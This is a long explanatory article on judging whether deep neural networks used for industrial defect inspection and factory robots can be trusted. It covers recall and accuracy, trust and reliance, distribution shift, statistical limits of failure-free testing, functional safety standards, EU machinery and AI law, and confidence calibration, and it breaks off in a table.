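# When deep neural networks can be trusted in industrial use, and what interpretability tools add to that judgement

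## What it means to trust a network on a production line

Manufacturers inspect parts for scratches, cracks, burns and stains before shipping them. At many sites people still do this by eye, and their attention lapses, as Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues note in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026). On other lines a camera photographs each part, and the output of a deep neural network determines whether the part passes. Such a network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic, and training on example images determines its numerical settings, often millions of them. No programmer writes the rule that separates good parts from bad, and nobody can simply read the rule off the settings. A factory's grounds for relying on the network therefore come mostly from tests on parts of known quality. Interpretability tools, which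 are methods for finding out how a network arrives at its outputs, may provide further grounds.

### From camera image to pass or reject

Engineers train a defect classifier on images of parts correctly labelled good or defective, adjusting its settings until its outputs match the labels. For a new image, the network computes a score between 0 and 1, which engineers commonly read as the probability of a defect. The factory chooses a threshold, and the line rejects any part that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more defects but also rejects more good parts.

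It is difficult to get enough defective parts to train a network. According to *Mixed supervision for surface-defect detection* (Božič, Tabernik and Skočaj, 2021), defects in large-scale production are a hundred, a thousand or even a million times rarer than good parts.

An anomaly detector avoids the shortage by training only on good parts. Ferrari and colleagues built one for strips of five plastic vials filled with liquid. It divides each strip's images into 60 patches (three frames, five vials, four regions per vial). An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, reduces each patch to 64 numbers. Its 2.8 million training and validation patches came only from good vials, so it reconstructs normal plastic and liquid well and defects badly. For example, it reconstructed one burn on a vial as a bubble. The anomaly score is 1 minus the structural similarity (a standard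 measure of how alike two images are) between the original patch and its reconstruction. If any patch's score exceeds the threshold for its region, the machine rejects the whole strip.

That last rule protects patients, but it also causes some good strips to be rejected. If each of a good strip's 60 patches had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding its threshold, independently of the others, about 6% of good strips would fail. Ferrari and colleagues had to retune their thresholds for this reason, which did require defective samples. On a separate test kit of 141 defective and 120 good products, the system classified 95.9% of strips correctly.

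### Misses, false alarms and accuracy

Both designs can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a defective part that the network passes as good. A false alarm, or false positive, is a good part that it flags as defective. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes how flagged boards in circuit-board assembly go to a manual station, where operators find that many of them are fine. These false alarms take up the operators' time, while a missed defect goes on to the customer.

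Two measures summarise the errors:

- Recall = defective parts caught ÷ all defective parts
- Accuracy = parts classified correctly ÷ all parts

KolektorSDD2, a public set of factory images, shows how much the two can differ. Božič and colleagues compiled it with the manufacturer Kolektor, whose inspection system photographed the parts in a controlled environment. The defects range from small scratches and spots to large surface flaws. The test set has 894 good parts and 110 defective ones. In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two networks and ran them on it: VGG16, a standard image classifier, and a version of it with an added attention module, which weights some image features more heavily than others.

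| | VGG16 | VGG16 with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Good parts passed | 887 | 881 |
| False alarms | 7 | 13 |
| Defective parts caught | 91 | 96 |
| Misses | 19 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Recall | 82.7% | 87.3% |

The plain VGG16 has an accuracy of (887 + 91) ÷ 1,004, or 97.4%. Its recall is 91 ÷ 110, or 82.7%, so it misses more than one defective part in six. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this because it mostly measures performance on good parts, which make up 89% of the test set. A system that passed every part would reach 89.0% accuracy and catch no defects. Accuracy can also rank networks in the wrong order. The plain VGG16 is slightly more accurate than the version with attention, although it lets five more defective parts through.

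The gap between accuracy and recall widens at realistic defect rates. If one part in a thousand were defective and the plain network kept the same error rates on good and on defective parts, its accuracy would rise to 99.2% while its recall stayed at 82.7%. The machine with no camera would have an even higher accuracy, 99.9%, because it passes every part.

VGG16 is an illustration here, since stronger networks exist. Božič and colleagues designed one for the task and reported its average precision, which summarises, over all thresholds, the trade-off between recall and the share of rejected parts that are defective. Average precision was 95.4% when every defective training image came with an outline of the defect, and 73.3% when images were labelled only "good" or "defective".

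### Reliability, trustworthiness and trust

Reliability has a settled meaning in engineering. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the American standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, follows an international standard in defining it as performing as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". On an inspection line, the requirement might be a limit on missed defects, and the conditions would include the lamp, the camera and the material. Reliability is a property of the system and does not depend on whether anyone has checked it.

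Trustworthiness means deserving reliance, and it covers more than reliability. NIST treats reliability as its necessary base and adds safety, security, transparency and other properties. Another international definition, which *Update Opacity* (2026) cites, requires a system to meet people's expectations "in a verifiable way". By that standard, a network that ran for a year without a miss could be reliable but not trustworthy if the plant kept no usable test records.

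*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrower sense of trust that suits a factory well. It calls a model trustworthy with respect to a contract, a stated behaviour that the model can maintain. "Misses fewer than one defect in a hundred on this line" is such a contract, and the VGG16 network above would break it. Requiring an explicit contract is useful because "we trust the system" leaves open what the system is trusted to do.

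Trust is a person's attitude, and a person may not trust a system even when it is right. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in which workers inspected products with the help of a numerical quality score from an AI system. Workers who saw only the score followed the system's accurate predictions 93.5% of the time and rejected the other 6.5%. Jacovi and colleagues use the term "disuse" for the general pattern, in which a system's trustworthiness exceeds people's trust in it.

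The reverse is misuse. Physicists who inspect silicon sensors for the CMS particle detector worried that their inspectors would approve every alarm if the software showed them only suspicious images, so they mixed in 10% normal ones (*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface*, 2023). The physicists expected this tendency but did not measure its size.

People can also trust a good system for a bad reason. An inspector may trust a system because its screen looks polished, and the system may be good, since a generous budget often pays for both. Jacovi and colleagues count such trust as unwarranted. They propose testing for it by measuring people's trust, making the model worse, and measuring trust again. If trust has not changed, it comes from something other than the model's performance.

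In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the word reliance only for observable behaviour, not for what people feel, and point out that someone may have to rely on a system they have a low opinion of. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the system where it is right and overrules it where it is wrong. An inspector who accepts every output of a very accurate network will get good results, but this reliance is not appropriate because the inspector does not distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

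### Three separate questions

Before it installs a network, and on every day that the network runs, a factory faces three questions:

- Is the network good enough overall?
- Is this particular output right?
- Do the conditions in which the factory tested the network still hold?

It is tempting to let an answer to one stand in for the others. The KolektorSDD2 figures show why that fails.

Suppose a customer accepts a recall of 82.7%, so the plain VGG16 is good enough overall. In the test, it passed 906 parts, 19 of which were defective, and neither accuracy nor recall helps an inspector find those 19. The network also gives each output a confidence score, which looks like the probability that the output is right. Dong and colleagues treated every pass with a confidence below 0.95 as doubtful. This flagged 2 of the 19 defective parts, along with 13 good ones, but the other 17 defective parts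 passed with a confidence of at least 0.95.

One kind of interpretability tool is the post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that engineers compute after training, without changing the network. In visual inspection it is usually a heatmap, which colours the regions of the image that counted most towards the output. Dong and colleagues compare two kinds of heatmap to flag likely misses.

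Correct individual outputs also do not show that the network is good overall. An engineer who picks ten of the 906 passed parts at random and examines them under a microscope will find all ten sound about four times in five. A network can also be poor overall and still be trustworthy on some parts. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that does no better than a coin toss on average, but an explanation shows that its errors fall mostly on certain kinds of case. A user who can recognise those cases can rely on the classifier for the rest.

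If conditions change, for example because a technician replaces the lamp above the line, the 978 correct outputs on 1,004 photographs may no longer be good evidence of how the network performs there. Similarly, *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) derives a way to set a threshold from images of good parts so as to limit false alarms, but the limit holds only if later good parts come from the same population. Ferrari and colleagues met the problem before their system went into use. They had photographed their training vials on a laboratory replica of the machine, and the liquid moves more on the real line because the vials have already travelled. They judged the difference harmless, based on their experience with earlier machines. Steady conditions alone prove little, since the VGG16 network goes on missing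 17% of defects if nothing on the line changes.

### How conditions change

Statisticians describe the parts on a line by a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives how often each image x occurs with each correct label y. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift, or distribution shift, as any difference in this distribution between an old data source and a new one. Three kinds of shift matter most in a factory, and they need different remedies.

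**The inputs change.** In covariate shift, the images look different, but the correct verdict for any given image stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a standard example, a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. Carpet mills face this shift routinely because new yarn lots, dye batches and patterns change what a normal carpet looks like. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends refreshing the anomaly detector's reference images on a schedule.

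**Defects become more or less frequent.** In label shift, the mix of labels changes, but good parts and defective parts each look the same as before. A similar change can occur in semiconductor plants, which estimate some properties of a silicon wafer from sensor readings instead of measuring every wafer. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses factory data in which the bulk of the target values moved upwards over the months. If a specification limit separates good wafers from bad, this shift changes the share of rejects.

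A change in the defect rate can greatly change the share of rejected parts that are defective, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. In the KolektorSDD2 test, 91 of the 98 parts that the plain VGG16 rejected were defective. At one defect per thousand parts, fewer than one in ten rejected parts would be defective. A factory that knows the new defect rate can use Bayes' theorem to correct the classifier's probabilities for this shift, by multiplying the odds that a part is defective by the ratio of the new defect odds to the old. If a classifier whose probabilities are accurate for the test set's mix gives a part a 90% probability of being defective, the corrected probability at one defect per thousand is about 7%.

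**The definition of a defect changes.** In concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes. For example, the trade association IPC revises its acceptance standard for assembled circuit boards every three years. *2015: Changes in Assembly and Acceptance Criteria Specs and Training Programs* (Wettermann, 2015) reports that the 2014 revision raised the limit on voids visible by X-ray in one common type of solder ball from 25% of the inspected area to 30%. The correct label for an X-ray image of a ball with 28% voids therefore changed from defective to acceptable.

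Whether a surface irregularity counts as a defect can also depend on the part. In *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025), a study of used components, the network had learned to associate certain irregularities with defects, but similar irregularities were acceptable on a slightly worn casting. *Shift Happens* rates this kind of shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship between image and label has changed in an unknown way. Rerunning the old test will not reveal the shift either, because the stored images still have their old labels and the network gets the same score as before.

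## How low a failure rate testing can show, and what standards ask for

A network is reliable enough if it meets a requirement such as "misses fewer than one defect in a hundred on this line". To test this, a factory must also decide how strong the evidence has to be, for example 95% confidence.

The tolerable miss rate depends on how many defective parts may reach the customer. If one part in a thousand is defective, a network that misses 17.3% of defects, as the plain VGG16 did on KolektorSDD2, lets through 173 defective parts per million produced. A customer who accepts ten per million needs a miss rate of at most 1%. If the part belongs in a brake and the customer accepts one in ten million, the miss rate must be at most 1 in 10,000.

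### What a test without a miss can show

Suppose the network's true miss rate is p, and engineers test it on n defective parts. If the parts are independent of one another, the network catches all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a perfect result improbable, so a perfect result is evidence against a large p. By convention, statisticians rule out every p at which a perfect result would occur less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives

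p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 parts, this is close to 3/n.

With 16 defective parts and no misses, the limit is 17.1%, so a network that catches all 16 could still miss one defect in six. KolektorSDD2 has 110 defective test parts, which gives a limit of 2.7%, so even a perfect score on that test set can't establish a miss rate below 1%. The table shows how many defective parts a network must catch, without a miss, to support stricter targets, assuming that one part in a thousand is defective and the line makes 10,000 parts a day.

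| Target miss rate | Defective parts needed | Parts produced meanwhile | Time on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 29,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 299,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 million | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 million | 8 years |

Most factories could not run the test in the last row. It would take eight years, and someone would have to find the defective parts among the 30 million by a better method than the network, because a defect that nobody notices is not counted.

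If the true miss rate were above the limit, fewer than one such test in twenty would end without a miss. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the limit.

Good networks often fail a test this strict. A network whose miss rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of passing without a miss, and for a 90% chance its miss rate must be about 1/28 of the target. If the network misses one defective part, the test can still support a rate of 1 in 10,000, but the factory needs about 47,400 defective parts instead of 30,000. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the miss rate for any number of misses. For the plain VGG16, with 19 misses in 110, that limit is about 24%.

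The false-alarm rate is much easier to bound, because good parts are plentiful. Testing a network on 2,995 good parts without a false alarm supports the claim that its rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The line in the table makes that many parts in under a day.

### How the premises fail in a factory

The formula treats each defective part as an independent trial, but defects tend to come in runs. A chipped tool may put the same scratch on ten parts in a row, and a network that catches one of them will probably catch all ten. Suppose a test has 300 defective parts from 30 such runs, and the network catches every one. Counting each part as a trial gives a limit of 1.0%. If the network always either catches all ten parts in a run or misses all ten, the test contains only 30 trials and the limit is 9.5%.

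The tested defects also have to resemble those that will occur in production. If a factory collects them from parts its inspectors rejected, the sample will exclude the defects the inspectors overlooked, which are probably the faint ones. The factory can get more samples by scratching good parts on purpose, but those scratches may be easier to see than natural ones. A random sample can also miss rare types of defect. If one type makes up 0.5% of all defects, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of that type. The limit still holds for defects on average, but the average is the wrong measure if the rare type is the one that causes injuries.

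Finally, a test result applies only to the exact system tested, including its threshold, camera and image-cropping software. If engineers retrain the network on the defects it missed, they must start counting again, because it is now a different network. Testing it on the same parts proves little, since it has learned from them. Picking the best of many candidates also weakens the evidence. If 20 networks all have a miss rate exactly at the limit and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. Networks with equal test scores can also behave differently in use.

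Conformal prediction, which sets thresholds to bound an error rate, also assumes that new data will resemble the old. A factory can't avoid this assumption by choosing a different formula.

### Failure rates too low to test

The problem is older than deep learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight-control software, which was commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. When testing is measured in hours, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of three divided by the number of hours. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion hours therefore takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

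Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a person should believe after a long run without failures. In terms of inspection, suppose an engineer begins with no idea of the miss rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the network then catches n defects without a miss, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it will also catch the next m:

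(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is about one half. So after 30,000 defects without a miss, there is a roughly even chance of at least one miss in the next 30,000.

These four researchers argued that testing alone can't show how reliable such systems are when the required failure rate is low enough. None of them concluded that the systems must be unreliable. Engineers have several ways to add evidence or reduce how much they need.

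One way to reduce the testing needed is to count earlier experience. In the Bayesian calculation, a good record on similar production lines is treated like defects already caught. To support 1 in 10,000 after testing only 3,000 defective parts, a factory would need earlier evidence worth about 27,000 more. That evidence counts only to the extent that the old lines resemble the new one. How closely they do is a judgement, like the one Ferrari and colleagues made about their laboratory vials. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this kind of reasoning in principle, but pointed out that anyone who has a very strong belief after a short test must have held most of it beforehand.

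Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to show a low failure rate, but the calculation depends on the systems failing independently. If two inspection systems each miss 1% of defects and their misses are independent, only 1 defect in 10,000 gets past both, and a factory can test each system with 299 defective parts. But some defects, such as faint scratches, are hard for both systems to detect. If the second system misses a tenth of the defects that the first one misses, 1 in 1,000 gets past both, which is ten times the rate calculated under independence. Butler and Finelli rejected the independence assumption for software because testing it at very low failure rates is as hard as testing the complete system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They ran 27 separately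 written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to share even more of their failures. A camera and an electrical test make a better pair, since a part that looks sound may still fail to conduct.

A factory can also release the network in stages, which limits the damage while evidence accumulates, though it doesn't improve the network. The formula above suggests how large the stages might be. For a 95% chance of no miss in the next stage, m should be about one nineteenth of n. After 3,000 defects without a miss, the next stage could therefore cover about 160 more before the factory stops to check.

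The safest way to gather evidence is to run the network alongside the inspectors and record its outputs without acting on them. This tests it on real parts under the factory's own lighting, but again can't count the defects that nobody finds. Suppose inspectors find 80 defective parts and the network finds 90, with 75 found by both, so that 95 are found in total. If their misses are independent, the estimated number of defective parts is 80 × 90 ÷ 75, or 96, so one has escaped both. If both tend to miss the same faint defects, the true number is higher, and the calculation won't show this. The factory therefore has to take a random sample of the parts that both passed and examine them more thoroughly.

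Mathematical proof avoids sampling, but its conclusions are narrower. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes methods that can prove that no small change to a given image will alter the network's output. Such a proof doesn't show that the original output was correct. The amount of computation also grows so quickly with network size that, at the time of the survey, exact methods worked only on small networks.

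### A humanoid robot at Mercedes-Benz

The strength of a success rate as evidence depends on the number of attempts behind it, as a recent trial shows. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), a humanoid robot running the model worked on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind calls a pilot.

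Infobae doesn't give the number of attempts, which is needed to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 17.6%. For 96 of 100 the limit would be 8.9%, and for 960 of 1,000 it would be 5.2%. What DeepMind counted as an attempt also matters. If each bracket was one attempt and failures were independent, the robot would get a whole tray of ten brackets right only 66% of the time.

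The figure does support the claim that a general-purpose robot can do this job on a working line and get it right most of the time. That is an achievement, because conditions vary more on a line than in a laboratory. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance fell very little in the move to the factory. But a 4% failure rate is not low, and more attempts would not change that. To reach 1 in 10,000, the robot would have to fail 400 times less often. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the remaining 4% to be difficult to eliminate. Another DeepMind manager, Carolina Parada, described a choice between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks.

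The 96% figure also doesn't measure safety. A dropped bracket delays work by a few seconds, and a worker can pick it up. Measuring how often the robot's arm might hit that worker requires a separate test and usually separate equipment. Safety standards deal with this second kind of failure.

### Functional safety standards

A safety function is a part of a machine's behaviour that protects people, such as stopping a robot when someone comes too close. The basic international standard for electronic safety functions, IEC 61508, sorts them into four levels by how often they may fail. For a function that has to act often, level 2 allows a rate between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours. Showing even the higher of these rates by testing one machine would take about three million hours, or 340 years, of running without failure.

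Engineers use data on a system's components to calculate how often its hardware will fail, instead of trying to show a very low failure rate by testing. For software, the standard prescribes methods of development and checking rather than a measured failure rate. Reviewers can, for instance, compare each part of a program with its specification. A trained network fits this approach badly because nobody wrote the rule it follows, and "recognise a person" is not a specification that a reviewer can check line by line.

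The standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed the gap in technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It also distinguishes between AI technology that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods exist yet. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements.

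In a factory, the most useful of these arrangements is often the conventional guard. If a laser scanner and an ordinary safety controller stop the robot whenever a person enters its area, the network that moves the arm can fail 4% of the time without putting that person in danger. Engineers then need strong evidence that the scanner is reliable, which they know how to provide.

A successor that does set requirements, TS 22440, is in preparation. ISO/IEC registered its first part, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. The second part gives guidance. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes both AI within a safety function and conventional functions that guard an AI system. The proposal also mentions specific details on machine learning. The third part contains examples and was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment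 period on 11 April 2026.

### Safety cases

When no test can show the required failure rate, engineers in several industries write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Huang and colleagues describe neural network testing as support for a safety case, not as proof that the system is safe.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, sets out a six-stage method, known as AMLAS, for writing the part of the safety case that concerns a trained model. For a camera that must stop a robot when a person approaches, the engineers first establish what the network contributes to safety, given the hazards of the whole machine. They turn this into testable requirements, such as detecting a person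 at three metres in time for the robot to stop, including when the person is crouching or the light is poor. They then justify their choice of data, their training method and their tests, which use data that the developers haven't seen. The last stage covers the installed system, including how it will detect conditions outside those it was built for.

At each stage, the engineers write down the claim, the evidence and why the evidence supports the claim. This shows the assumptions behind the zero-failure bound, so a reviewer can ask why 300 images from three days should represent a year of production. A miss rate reported alone would not prompt that question. The argument can still be wrong, because a team can carefully justify using data that turn out to be unrepresentative. AMLAS also gives no formula for converting the quality of the argument into a failure rate.

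### European law on machinery and AI

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to involve an outside assessment body in approving safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one with fixed settings does. Either way, a camera that detects people would be on the Regulation's second list, which includes all protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess products on that list themselves if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU accepts as a way of meeting the law.

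Under the Regulation, machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The manufacturer must also prevent hazardous changes to the settings, including those the machine makes while learning. This also protects the statistical evidence, because a test result is of little use once the system has changed. But the Regulation sets no maximum failure rate for a network. The manufacturer has to estimate the risk from the probability and severity of injury, and reduce it.

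The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in products that require outside assessment. Providers must make these systems appropriately accurate and robust and state their accuracy in the instructions, but here too the law gives no number for what is appropriate.

The European Union postponed these duties in an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

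For most defect inspection, the amendment's dates matter less than its new rule that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component. A network that looks for scratches on casings is therefore not high-risk on that ground, and the factory and its customers can decide what miss rate to accept. The exemption does not apply if a failure of the AI would endanger health and safety. Whether it covers a network that inspects brake parts is open to argument. A missed crack could kill someone, but the law defines a safety component as a component of a product or of an AI system, and the network is part of the inspection machine, not of the brake.

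The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead write corresponding duties into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a short legal commentary, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Until harmonised standards on AI exist for machinery, manufacturers may show that their high-risk AI complies by following the standards written for the AI Act.

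Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* confirms that, in principle, manufacturers will no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Industry and critics disagree about whether this is an improvement. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from a trade association, welcomes the end of double assessment and estimates that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer will save up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that strict, binding rules will no longer apply directly to AI that protects workers. Who is right depends largely on the duties the Commission has yet to write. If it carries over the AI Act's duties in full, workers lose little and manufacturers still need only one assessment.

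### Whether any of these rules require explanations

Huang and colleagues define trustworthiness as certification plus explanation. An authority approves the product before use, and if the product later behaves unexpectedly, investigators can find out why. The standards and laws above put far more weight on certification.

TR 5469 discusses transparency and explainability as properties of AI that affect risk, but can't require them. AMLAS always calls for requirements on performance and robustness, and engineers may add one for interpretability if they can link it to safety.

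The EU's Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring reasons. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". A robot could arguably meet this requirement with a display that reads "stopping: person ahead". That message would help a worker anticipate the machine, but it needn't show which features of the camera image led the network to detect a person. The regulation also requires these machines to record data on safety-related decisions made by software and to keep the data for a year so that a national authority can check compliance. A log of inputs and outputs might be enough for that.

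The AI Act is broader. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 adds that the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Since the new machinery duties must reflect both articles, some version of this wording should apply to factory robots by August 2028. Neither article prescribes a method, so a provider might offer heatmaps or argue that a well-tested confidence score and clear instructions are enough.

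Only Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and only to people whom the decision significantly affects, such as job applicants whom an employer rejected with the help of a high-risk system. It doesn't cover an inspector who wants to know why the network passed a cracked casting.

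## Confidence, referral to a person, and conformal guarantees

To judge whether a particular output is right, a factory can start with the network's confidence score, which the network already computes. The factory can act on the confident outputs and refer the other parts to an inspector. This works only if the low scores fall on the parts the network gets wrong and the factory chooses a threshold that fits the cost of the network's errors.

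### Softmax confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier gives each possible label a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The network outputs the label with the largest p_k, and that value is its confidence. With two labels, the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. If the logit for "good" is 3 higher than the logit for "defective", the confidence in "good" is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻³), or 95.3%. The other 4.7% is the network's probability of a defect.

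The formula does not ensure that 95.3% of such parts are good. Training rewards a network for raising the probability of the correct label, even on training images it already classifies correctly. Its logits and confidence can therefore keep growing without any gain in accuracy on new parts.

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort test images into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the images:

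ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) gives figures for a network that classifies surface defects, tested on 270 images:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 50.6% | 85.7% |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 79.9% | 100% |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 90–100% | 100% |

The first row adds 1.8 percentage points to the ECE, the second 16.6 and the third at most 1.2, so the total is between 18 and 20 points. This network is underconfident. Overconfidence is more common in modern networks and more dangerous, because it hides errors.

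Calibration is hard to measure on a small test set. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, classified printing defects on Philips electric shavers and had only 24 real images for testing. The ECE on three defect types ranged from 9 to 27 points, depending on the method and the amount of synthetic training data. A perfectly calibrated network that always had 80% confidence would show an ECE of about 6 or 7 points on 24 images by chance.

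The simplest fix is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the logits by one number, T, before the softmax, and choose the T that makes the correct labels of a held-out set most probable. With T = 2, the logit gap of 3 becomes 1.5 and the confidence falls from 95.3% to 81.8%. With two labels, this doesn't change the order of the parts from most to least doubtful, so it can't help a factory find more errors among a given number of referred parts. Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), a detector's accuracy stayed at 93.0% after temperature scaling, but its ECE rose from 13.8 to 25.5 points.

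Good calibration is not enough either. If one part in a thousand is defective, a program that gives every part a 0.1% probability of a defect is perfectly calibrated and useless for inspection.

### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

In a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks separately and average their probabilities. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses five networks with the same design but different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on images like those they learned from and may disagree on others, so their disagreement is a second warning signal. Using five networks instead of one takes five times the training and five times the computation for each part.

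Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, a dark spot in a blurred photograph might be a pit or a shadow, and a better camera would help settle which, but more training images would not. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, for example about a type of defect that was missing from the training set, and more examples of that defect help reduce it.

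A common method separates the two with entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. A 50:50 split has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. If every member gives a part a 50% probability of being defective, the total is 1 bit, and all of it counts as aleatoric. If half the members give 99% and half give 1%, the average is still 50%, so the total is also 1 bit. But each member's entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits count as epistemic.

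This calculation is less informative than it looks. According to *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detect unfamiliar images about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty do, although epistemic estimates are the ones meant for that purpose. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, note that the field has no universally accepted definition of either kind. They have released 13 datasets for which the true uncertainty is known, so that researchers can check the methods against it.

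The shaver study shows the problem in a factory setting. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues compared an ensemble with a Bayesian network, which draws some of its settings at random for each run, so repeated runs on one image can disagree. On two defect types, the Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty was 0.00 in every experiment, even though its training set had only ten real images of each type. The ensemble's was above zero on the same 16 test images. The researchers attribute the zeros to the estimation method and the small test rather than a real absence of uncertainty, so an inspector who took them literally would wrongly conclude that the network had nothing left to learn about these defects.

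### Which scores catch a network's own errors

For referral, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. One measure of that order is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a more doubtful score than a randomly chosen right one. Assigning scores at random would give an AUROC of about 50%.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of images whose outputs the factory accepts, and selective risk is the share of those outputs that are wrong. To draw the curve, engineers sort the test images from highest to lowest model confidence and calculate the risk as they accept more of them. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

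*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) reports points on this curve for a vision transformer, a widely used kind of image network, and for an ensemble of three. Both were tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

| | Single network | Ensemble of three |
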